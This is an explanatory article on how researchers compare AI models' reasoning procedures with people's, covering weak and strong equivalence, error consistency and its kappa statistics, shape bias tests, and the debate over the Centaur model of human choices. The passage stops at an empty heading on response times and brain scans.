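# Measuring whether an AI model reasons the way people do

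## What it means for two systems to reason alike

An AI model can give the same answer as a person and reach it by a different route. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy compare the routes, partly to learn how people think and partly to judge whether a model that does well in tests will do well anywhere else. Medical photographs supply the usual worry. A model might correctly call a skin lesion cancerous because of an unrelated blip in the picture, which is the example near the start of MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?*

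Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 130 lesions on bare skin and again with the violet ink that surgeons use to mark a site. Of the 107 harmless moles, the network mistook 17 for melanoma on bare skin and 58 with the ink. Cropping the pictures to the lesion cut the number to 3. The network also caught all 23 melanomas in the inked pictures, against 22 on bare skin, so the ink may have contributed to at least one correct diagnosis. Winkler and colleagues suspect that melanomas in the training pictures had often been marked with ink. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on skin diagnosis, describes a similar problem with rulers. Clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the picture is correlated with cancer regardless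 of what the lesion looks like.

If ink and rulers appear in the same pattern in the test pictures as in the training pictures, an accuracy score won't reveal that a model relies on them. Somebody has to look at how the model decides. MIT News describes a dermatologist who did, using software that showed which parts of each picture had influenced the prediction. After about half an hour he decided not to trust the model, because too many of its predictions were based on artefacts in the image.

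Newer models have the problem too. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, studied OpenFlamingo, an open model that takes pictures and text. Adding blue or purple dots to pictures of skin raised the probability the model gave the word "malignant". This happened on darker skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on lighter skin only without them. So the same model may decide in different ways depending on the skin tone and the prompt.

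Language models that write out their reasoning raise a similar doubt. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. When he wrote, one such model had already solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but scientists still disagreed about what these models were doing when they produced their steps.

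### Weak and strong equivalence

A decision procedure is the series of steps a system takes to get from an input to an answer. Cognitive alignment is the degree to which a system reaches its answers the way people do, or the way one particular person does. Two systems can give the same answers by different procedures, so matching answers don't establish cognitive alignment. Cognitive scientists mark this distinction with standard terms from Zenon Pylyshyn's 1984 work. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure.

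Dawson, in the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, illustrates weak equivalence with ELIZA, a 1966 chat program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA fitted the user's sentences into templates and filled in a reply. It was hard to convince some users that they weren't talking to a person. While the conversation held up, ELIZA produced the same sort of output as a therapist but, unlike a therapist, did not understand what was said.

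In a hypothetical case, a hospital has one organ and two patients who could receive it. Two numbers describe each patient: the years of life the transplant would add and the years the patient has waited. For example, (10, 1) describes a patient who would gain ten years and has waited one.

Rule A adds each patient's life-years to twice their wait and picks the patient with the higher total. Rule B picks the patient with the larger gain, unless the gains differ by less than 3, in which case it picks the one who has waited longer. People sometimes use threshold rules like Rule B.

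| Pair | Totals under rule A | Rule A picks | Difference in gains | Rule B picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) or (4, 2) | 12 and 8 | (10, 1) | 6 | (10, 1) |
| (8, 1) or (7, 5) | 10 and 17 | (7, 5) | 1 | (7, 5) |
| (10, 1) or (5, 6) | 12 and 17 | (5, 6) | 5 | (10, 1) |

Suppose a doctor follows rule B and a model follows rule A. They would give the organ to the same patient in each of the top two pairs, but to different patients in the bottom pair. A tester who used only the top two pairs might wrongly conclude that the model decides as the doctor does.

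More test items don't necessarily help. If one patient in a pair is ahead on both gain and wait, both rules pick that patient, so a thousand such pairs would give 100% agreement and no information about the procedure. Leaving ties aside, and with whole numbers of years, the rules disagree only when one patient would gain at least 3 years more and the other has waited longer by more than half that difference. If a test has 50 such pairs and 950 on which the rules agree, overall agreement is 95%. That looks like a near match with a little noise, even though the doctor and the model disagree on all 50 pairs that can distinguish their rules.

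Well-chosen items can separate rule A from rule B because the rules give different answers for some items. They can't separate rule A from a different procedure that always gives the same answers. Rule A computes a total for each patient, but a system could instead subtract one patient's gain from the other's, do the same with their waits, double the difference in waits and see which difference is larger. Its choices would match rule A's on every possible pair.

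This is normal, because if one algorithm can compute a function, indefinitely many can, as Buller points out in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Under Buller's strict definition of strong equivalence, two procedures must be weakly equivalent, each intermediate state in one must correspond to exactly one state in the other, and the moves between states must correspond as well. By this definition, the subtracting version is not strongly equivalent to rule A.

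Two systems can give the same answer to every input but compute it differently. Buller discusses whether this difference matters, using an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, which suggests that it just repeats its input, but it returns 126 for the input 6. One formula that fits is (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. The programmer then reveals that the machine actually adds 2n − n at the end instead of n, which gives the same result. Flanagan would accept both formulas as explanations. Buller objects that they are rival claims about how the machine computes its answer, and that only one of them is true.

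Flanagan's tolerance becomes a problem when the task changes, though it seems harmless to somebody who only wants to predict the answers. If the new task is to rate one patient alone, a system that follows rule A can give a rating, but the subtracting system can't because it has nothing to subtract from.

To distinguish procedures that give identical answers, a researcher needs evidence beyond the answers themselves. Dawson, following Pylyshyn, lists the relative difficulty of different problems, the errors a system makes and signs of its intermediate states. In the transplant case, a chooser using rule A always needs the waiting times, while one using rule B can ignore them whenever the gains differ by 3 or more. A researcher can therefore tell the rules apart by hiding the waiting times and seeing who asks for them, even on a pair where both rules pick the same patient.

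### How finely to describe a procedure

Whether two procedures count as the same depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr set out the usual three levels in 1982: what a system computes, what algorithm it uses, and what hardware it runs on. Rules A and B differ at the first level because they compute different functions. Rule A and its subtracting version compute the same function with different algorithms. A nurse doing rule A's sums mentally and a laptop doing the same sums compute the same function with roughly the same algorithm, but on different hardware.

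The middle level has layers of its own, so it can be hard to say whether two systems take the same steps. The laptop might double the wait in one operation, while the nurse adds the number to itself. Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, argues that there is no neutral way to decide whether these are the same step, because every description of an algorithm presumes some set of basic operations, which he calls the functional architecture. He borrows two warnings from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI who studied how people solve problems. If the steps are too coarse, the real problem-solving may be hidden inside one of them. If they are too fine, each looks arbitrary, because the description leaves out the larger plan that determines what comes next.

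Pylyshyn's criterion is that a basic step must have no intermediate states that represent anything. Finding such states shows that a step isn't basic, but no experiment can prove that a step is basic, because a cleverer one may always reveal a smaller step within it.

Strong equivalence in this full sense requires the same algorithm built from the same basic operations, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that between a person and a neural network. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, instead treat equivalence as a continuum. At one end, a model only has to produce the right outputs, while at the other it has to meet every possible constraint, and the only adequate model of a person is a whole person. Useful claims lie in between, and they need to specify the level at which the two systems are alike. For example, someone could test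 the claim that a model weighs gain against wait by adding them up, as a particular doctor does, but not the claim that it thinks like a doctor.

### Block's lookup table

A very simple procedure could produce good answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines a machine that has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed in advance every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. On each turn, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Its reply makes sense whatever the other party types, yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers.

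Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, but he doesn't require that processing to be human. In his view, Martians who behaved as we do but had quite different mental machinery would still be intelligent, and denying it would be chauvinism. So finding that a model reasons differently from people doesn't by itself show that it reasons badly or not at all.

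The obvious objection to Block's lookup table is that nobody could build it. Block himself calculates that if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Functionalists hold that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. They can argue that any machine that could physically exist must produce its answers from a store vastly smaller than the table, and so has to compress. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed explicitly requiring compression of any machine that takes a conversational test of this kind.

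Compression limits which procedures a system can use. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below a million has 10^12 entries, while instructions for adding in columns and carrying fit on an index card. A small device that always adds correctly must therefore exploit the structure of addition. But it could add in columns, convert to binary first, or count up in ones, which is slow but also compact. The size limit rules out the table but none of these procedures, so a comparison with people has to begin by distinguishing among them.

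Block replies that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute them. Anyone who adds the condition that a system must avoid an explosive search has also conceded that a system's internal workings matter. That concession is enough for the purpose of comparing models with people.

Other critics defend the table or explain its lack of intelligence differently. McDermott argues that it could be an "optimized" version of an intelligent program, automatically rewritten as a list, and that we should then attribute to it whatever mental states we attribute to the program. That may be right, but the rewriting would have removed the program's intermediate steps, so the two would still be only weakly equivalent. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner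 process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

A lookup table can hold the answers to a fixed test, though not all the replies needed for an hour of free conversation. Three stored lines would get a perfect score on the three transplant pairs above, and a model trained on a benchmark's questions can answer some of them from memory. To learn about a system's procedure, a tester therefore needs items that the system hasn't seen.

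### What every comparison needs

Researchers compare procedures using very different data, from mistakes to brain scans, but every sound comparison has the same parts. The first is a level of description. In the transplant case, the comparison might cover whether the chooser adds up the numbers or applies a cutoff, but not how the chooser stores them.

Comparing how people and a model reason requires a measurement of each. For people, this could be their choices, their response times, where they look, or what they say while thinking. For the model, it could be its choices, internal activity, or written reasoning. The two measurements have to correspond, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if a model gives one patient a probability of 70% when choosing between patients, that could correspond to 70% of people choosing that patient or to one person feeling fairly sure.

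A similarity score is a number for how closely the two measurements match. The simplest is the percentage of items on which both systems give the same answer. The software in the dermatologist's case scores the overlap between the region a person marked in the picture and an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel influenced the model.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the noise ceiling, which is the highest score a model could be expected to reach given that people disagree with one another. Because of that disagreement, the ceiling is usually below 100%. Suppose ten people each choose between the patients in four pairs, and they split 10–0, 9–1, 7–3 and 6–4. A model that gives one fixed answer per pair does best by siding with the majority each time. It then matches 10 + 9 + 7 + 6 = 32 of the 40 human choices, so the ceiling is 80%. A model that sides with the minority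 on the last pair matches 30 of the 40, or 75%, which is 25 points below a perfect score but only 5 points below the ceiling.

Two of the ten people, picked at random, agree on only 70% of the pairs on average. A model at 80% predicts the group better than a typical member does, so although it forecasts people well, it is in one sense a poor imitation of a person. Which figure to use as the ceiling depends on whether the researcher wants a forecast or an imitation. If the target is one particular person, the ceiling is how often that person gives the same answers when asked the same questions twice.

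The last part is a control, which is the score of a system known to lack the property being measured. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show what can happen without one. They trained a skin-cancer model on pictures that never contained the outline of a microscope lens, then audited it on pictures in which the outline increasingly accompanied melanoma. They used a linear probe, a common auditing tool that is trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. The probe assigned the lens outline up to 12% of the total importance it divided among the candidate properties, though the model could not have learned to rely on the outline. Their own method assigned it less than 1% in the model's last two layers. An auditor who used only the probe, without such a control, would have wrongly reported that the model used the lens outline as a shortcut.

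Comparisons with human behaviour also need controls. Centaur is a language model trained further on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. Its developers presented its success at predicting people as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues gave one of the experiments, a two-stage choice task, to other language models that lacked this training and could only look up how the task was structured. These models fitted the human choices about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. On that task, at least, Centaur's close fit to people is not evidence that its extra training gave it a human procedure.

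## Comparing mistakes item by item

A correct answer reveals little about how a system reached it, since every competent procedure produces the same one, but a mistake can reveal more. For example, the skin-cancer network's reliance on ink showed up as false alarms on harmless moles.

Suppose a person and a model each name the object in 100 pictures, and each gets 80 right. They might miss the same 20 pictures, or the model might miss 20 that the person finds easy. Their accuracy is the same in both cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) traces the idea of comparing individual responses back to the psychologist David Green, who argued in the 1960s that theories of perception should predict how people respond to each stimulus. He expected accuracy to stop being a useful measure once the theories got good. Image classifiers may have reached that point. In *LAION-C* (Li,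 Klein and colleagues, 2025), 19 people and 58 vision models classified heavily distorted pictures, and the best models matched or beat the best people.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a score called error consistency. It ignores which answer each observer gave and records only whether the answer was right. It then applies Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters:

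kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their mistakes fell independently of each other. Suppose the 100 pictures come out like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

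Observed agreement is 0.80. Two independent observers with 80% accuracy would both be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 would mean that the two miss exactly the same pictures, a kappa of 0 that their mistakes overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative kappa that they overlap less.

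The correction for chance agreement is large when both observers are accurate. Two independent observers with 95% accuracy agree on about 90% of items by chance alone.

Kappa can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal. Suppose the person still gets 80 pictures right but the model gets 95. They agree most if the person also missed all five of the pictures that the model missed. Observed agreement is then 0.85. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so kappa is at most 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. A model that makes no mistakes gets a kappa of 0 against anyone who makes some. A low kappa may therefore mean only that the model is better at the task.

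In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. On 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and slightly higher, at 0.080, between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012.

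CORnet-S scored 0.066, although its developers had designed it to resemble the primate visual system and presented it as the best current model of part of that system. Its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the brain-inspired design had hardly changed which pictures the network got wrong.

### How far to trust a kappa

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more concrete way to interpret kappa. It describes a hypothetical model that copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If the model and the person have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. In the first example, the model behaves as if it copied 37.5% of the person's results.

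When the model and the person have different accuracies, kappa depends on both the share of results the model copies and the gap in accuracy. The model with 95% accuracy, at its maximum kappa of 0.35, behaves as if it copied only a quarter of the person's results and got everything else right. Klein and colleagues point out that this problem disappears if people get half the items right, because kappa then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy.

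Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimate how noisy by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. For the 100 pictures in the first example, it would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.6. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines reported in earlier work. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%.

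They then reanalysed model-vs-human, a widely used benchmark with 17 sets of altered pictures and several people's answers to each. People's mistakes still matched one another's better than the 52 models' mistakes matched people's. The ranking of the models was less certain. Every model's uncertainty interval overlapped with its neighbours', so many of the reported differences between models could be noise. On Brain-Score, which ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been the second best.

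### Newer models and silhouettes

Most of those models are now old. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) tested 45 models, from early classifiers to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to study Gestalt grouping, the way people organise parts into wholes. One of the four tasks was to name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes, for which ten people's answers were already public. The average kappa between two of those people was 0.489, which serves as the noise ceiling.

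| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person, but only the four at the top of the table also reached the ceiling. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why the others fell short. SigLIP, for example, could have scored up to about 0.66 against a person of average accuracy. Newer models weren't reliably more human-like either, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored well below Opus 4.6.

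Scoring above the ceiling doesn't make a model more human than people. The people varied a lot, with kappas between pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812, and the most typical person scored 0.616 against the other nine. The test also used only eighty pictures, less than a tenth of the number Klein and colleagues recommend, so the order of the models near the top means little. And because the silhouettes and answers have been public for years, some models may have been trained on them. Still, the results differ greatly from those of 2020, and a few models now seem to share people's mistakes on this task about as much as another person does.

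The resemblance doesn't extend to other tasks. When Athreya and Malladi asked which of three objects was the odd one out, Claude Opus 4.6 made the same choice as people 40.4% of the time. Always picking the same position would have scored 39%. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people and models answered questions about pictures, the best kappas between a model and people were about 0.4. The kappa between one person and the rest was higher, at 0.63, among participants who knew what to look for before they saw the picture.

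### Whether the wrong answers coincide

Error consistency treats all shared mistakes alike. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a model calls it a bicycle, the score counts that as agreement because both are wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) introduced misclassification agreement to measure whether the wrong labels match. It is the kappa between the two observers' labels, calculated only on the items both got wrong.

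Suppose that in the first example, each observer labeled five of the ten pictures they both missed "dog" and the other five "bear", and that their labels matched on eight. Observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so misclassification agreement is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This calculation uses only ten of the 100 pictures, and when observers are accurate, there may be almost no pictures that both missed.

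In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (March 2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues applied both scores to 31 models, using 14 kinds of distortion from model-vs-human. Each kind comes in several strengths, but a given strength of blur is not comparable to the same strength of noise, so they grouped the pictures by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy. They left out the hardest group, where people were guessing.

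The two scores can differ. At low contrast, people agreed closely on which pictures they couldn't recognise, but they gave different wrong labels. Random noise and moderate blur produced similar error consistency among people, but they were much more likely to give the same wrong label with noise than with blur. Xu and colleagues suggest that some distortions create a "false lead", a specific wrong object that several people see. A model that gives the same wrong labels probably relies on some of the same features as people do.

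How the models ranked depended on how distorted the pictures were. On moderately distorted pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, a newer design that was often more accurate on clear pictures. On severely distorted pictures, the vision transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and for some distortions the convolutional networks' scores fell almost to zero. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, did well at both levels of distortion. Several models came close to the agreement among people on misclassification agreement alone when the distortion was moderate, but none did on the two scores combined. The 31 models didn't include recent chat models such as those that did well on silhouettes.

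Comparing specific wrong answers can also reveal an effect that doesn't appear in an overall score. In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) trained four small vision-language models either on people's choices or on the correct labels, then tested them on pictures from a separate experiment with 145 observers. Where an observer had made a mistake, training on human choices made a model 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more likely to pick the same wrong answer. But when Hou scored the probability the models gave to all the observers' choices, right and wrong, the models trained on correct labels predicted better in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive.

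### Items on which rival rules disagree

Ordinary photographs have the same problem as the transplant case, where rules A and B gave the same answer on most pairs of patients. A photograph of an elephant shows both its shape and its skin, so a system that relies on either will name it correctly. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture with pictures that give one object the surface of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock.

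*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test works. An algorithm that imitates artistic styles combined 160 pictures chosen for shape with 48 chosen for texture to make 1,280 test pictures. The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture, and is the share of those answers that match the shape. People score about 0.96, while the convolutional networks of the time relied mostly on texture.

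Some models have since closed that gap. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compare several on model-vs-human:

| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71% |
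| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72% |

A model can prefer shape over texture, as people do, without making the same mistakes as people. ViT-22B has a much higher shape bias than OpenCLIP but a slightly lower error consistency. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision models still relied mainly on texture, while models that also learned from language relied more on shape.

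Researchers had suggested that Imagen's choices were human-like because it had learned to generate pictures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) likewise describes generative models as relying much more on shape than traditional networks do. Wolff and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the pictures for OpenCLIP, its shape bias rose to 0.91 and its error consistency to 0.35. Blurring the pictures worked better still, and neither change required retraining.

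They argue that blur works because it approximates what the human visual system picks up in a fifth of a second. Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which may account for some of the gain. They calculate that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, at 67% accuracy. This maximum falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%, so a nearly perfect model can't closely match human mistakes on these pictures.

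Kim and colleagues show problems with the shape-bias score. A model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% scores 0.8, the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%, even though the first model names either cue in only 10% of pictures. Many of the pictures are also unclear. When 88 people tried to identify the separate cues, their agreement on a kappa-type scale was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

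The result even depends on which labels a model may use. When standard convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When they had to choose from a short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 0.16 with all the labels and 0.40 with the short list. Kim and colleagues propose a new set of pictures with clearer cues, and separate scores for shape and texture.

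An algorithm can search for pictures on which two models disagree, so a researcher doesn't need to know in advance what the rival rules are. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) did this with four adversarially robust models, which are trained to keep their answer when someone makes tiny changes to a picture to fool them. Some earlier findings suggested that such training brings models closer to human vision.

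Researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two models would classify it differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture. On the pictures designed to divide it from another model, each model agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, the models agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

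People choose between two options, and the two models being compared always disagree, so every human choice matches exactly one of them. The average score across the four models therefore has to be about 50%, whatever people choose. But a single model could have scored much higher. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a model that shared people's category boundaries scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. None of the four scored near that range, so none of them has the same category boundaries as people.

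A fairer estimate of the gap comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. Their answers matched an individual participant's 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants' answers matched 81.3% of the time. The pictures still came from a search for disagreement among models of the same kind, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of the 17 models matched people more closely.

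### From shared mistakes to a shared procedure

Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared procedure, because weakly equivalent systems make the same mistakes even if they follow different steps.

A more ordinary reason for caution is that some pictures are harder than others for almost any system. Suppose 50 pictures are so clear that two observers get all of them right, and 50 are so blurred that each observer gets 60% right, with mistakes that fall independently. Each observer is 80% accurate overall. They agree on all the clear pictures and on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the blurred ones, or 76% in total. Expected agreement is 68%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. Kappa is positive only because blur makes the task harder for both observers, and within the blurred pictures alone it is 0. Comparing pictures of similar difficulty, as Xu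 and colleagues do, removes much of this effect.

A low kappa can also have more than one cause, even when accuracies match. Two people who use the same procedure but make random slips will miss different pictures, so the noise ceiling is below 1. The two systems may also receive different information. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures they gave OpenCLIP, its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, although its weights had not changed. At least part of the original gap therefore came from the detail in the pictures the network received rather than from how it processed that detail.

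Shared mistakes are better evidence when they are specific and when rival procedures predict different ones. If a model classifies a bear with a clock's texture as a clock, it is probably using texture, because a system that used shape would have classified it as a bear. That inference requires two candidate procedures and the answer each would give. Kappa doesn't provide these, so researchers have to propose the procedures and work out which mistakes each would produce, as they do when they infer a program from a set of wrong answers.

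## Inferring a procedure from answers

Researchers can also start from people's answers and build a model that would produce them. One recent project trained a neural network to predict what people choose, and another wrote a short program for each wrong answer. Both reproduce a good share of human behaviour, but it is less clear that either has found the procedure people use.

### How Centaur learned to predict people

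Centaur, the language model trained on human decisions, is the larger of the two projects. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote every experiment by hand as text, so that one document contains the instructions and everything a participant saw and did in a session.

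They then froze the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and added a set of new ones 0.15% as large. During training, Centaur predicted each next word in the documents, but only its errors in predicting the participants' responses changed the new weights. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The test score is the average negative log-likelihood. For each choice, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. Lower scores are better, and a model that guesses between two options, giving each a probability of 0.5, scores 0.69.

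Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.44, equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of 64% every time. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%). Established cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task, scored 0.56 (57%), and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

Harder tests used experiments that were not in the training data, including a version of the two-step task. In the usual story, a participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. The participant then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship makes the rarer flight and the participant finds treasure. Someone who repeats any choice that led to treasure will take the same ship again, while someone who plans will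 switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet. Centaur's training data included the spaceship story, but the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options with unknown rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
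| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The comparison with cognitive models favors Centaur, which reads each participant's earlier choices and can adjust to that person, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted the cognitive models with one set of parameters for all participants. In the three-option task, the cognitive model used parameters fitted to a two-option task and scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 for random guessing. This shows that the model transfers badly to a new task, but not how well it would do with parameters fitted to that task.

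Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole sessions, feeding its own choices back to it. On the two-step task, some of its simulated participants repeated choices that had been rewarded, some planned, and some mixed the two, in roughly the same proportions as people. This is a harder test than predicting the next choice, because a model that drifts from human behaviour has no human choices to correct it.

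### Whether predicting people explains them

Binz and colleagues argue that most existing models handle only one kind of task, that understanding the mind requires an integrated theory, and that a model that predicts behaviour in any domain would be an important step towards such a theory. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) accept this reasoning at face value but deny that Centaur is the right kind of model. They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms in cognitive terms, and that Centaur proposes none. In their view, Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

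Orr and colleagues support this mainly by arguing that a real theory rules some results out. Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts to build a general model of the mind from fixed components, could not produce memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better recall of longer lists. They think Centaur could learn to reproduce either, because its training method can pick up almost any statistical regularity. They also ask what anyone would learn if Centaur's predictions failed, since the fault could lie in the data, the training method, the architecture or any of the 70 billion parameters.

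The objection still stands despite a result from Binz and colleagues that seems to answer the first point. In an experiment in which participants predicted another player's moves in economic games, Centaur was right about human players 64% of the time and about an artificial player only 35% of the time, the same pattern the original participants showed. This result describes the finished model, while the objection concerns what the same training could have produced from different data. The objection doesn't show that Centaur's internal procedure differs from a person's, only that a good fit would be expected whether or not it does.

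Da Pelo and colleagues do argue that the procedures differ. They call Centaur's resemblance to people functional, meaning that it lies in the outputs, and not structural, meaning that it lies in the mechanism. From research on the two-step task they derive four requirements for a human-like mechanism:

- It updates its estimate of each option's value a little after every result.
- It works out the value of a ship from where the ship usually goes.
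- It remembers the first choice until the outcome arrives.
- Its memory holds only a few items.

By their count, Centaur meets only the third.

Da Pelo and colleagues based this count on Centaur's design and didn't examine its internal activity. They say it fails the first requirement because its weights don't change during the task, but its prompt contains the results of earlier trials, so its estimates could still change from trial to trial. They say it fails the second because it has no explicit table of where each ship goes, but a network might represent that information in another form. Its failure on the fourth is much harder to dispute, because people hold about three or four items in working memory, while Centaur can consult a prompt of tens of thousands of words or word fragments.

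Changing the experiment should reveal a missing limit of this kind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) report that simple manipulations or absurd instructions lead Centaur to "wildly implausible behaviour", which they attribute to the lack of basic human constraints. A human procedure and a statistical imitation are likely to give different answers on such tests, but not in ordinary experiments. Bowers and colleagues add that even a model that passed these tests would not by itself explain anything.

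Centaur also may not have done the same task as the participants. In one experiment, people pressed a button when they saw one colour and held back when they saw another, while Centaur read sentences saying which colour appeared. In some experiments, the response times were numbers in the text. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody had given people the text versions, so it was unknown whether people would behave the same way.

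Some of the evidence against Centaur is weak too. The language models that Da Pelo and colleagues compared with Centaur on the two-step task scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to its 0.51. But those models could consult a file that included which aliens would give treasure on each trial, which the participants couldn't know. Without the current trial's rewards, the two models that were retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, almost the same as guessing. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with Centaur's. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Centaur's training was unnecessary.

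### Response times and brain scans

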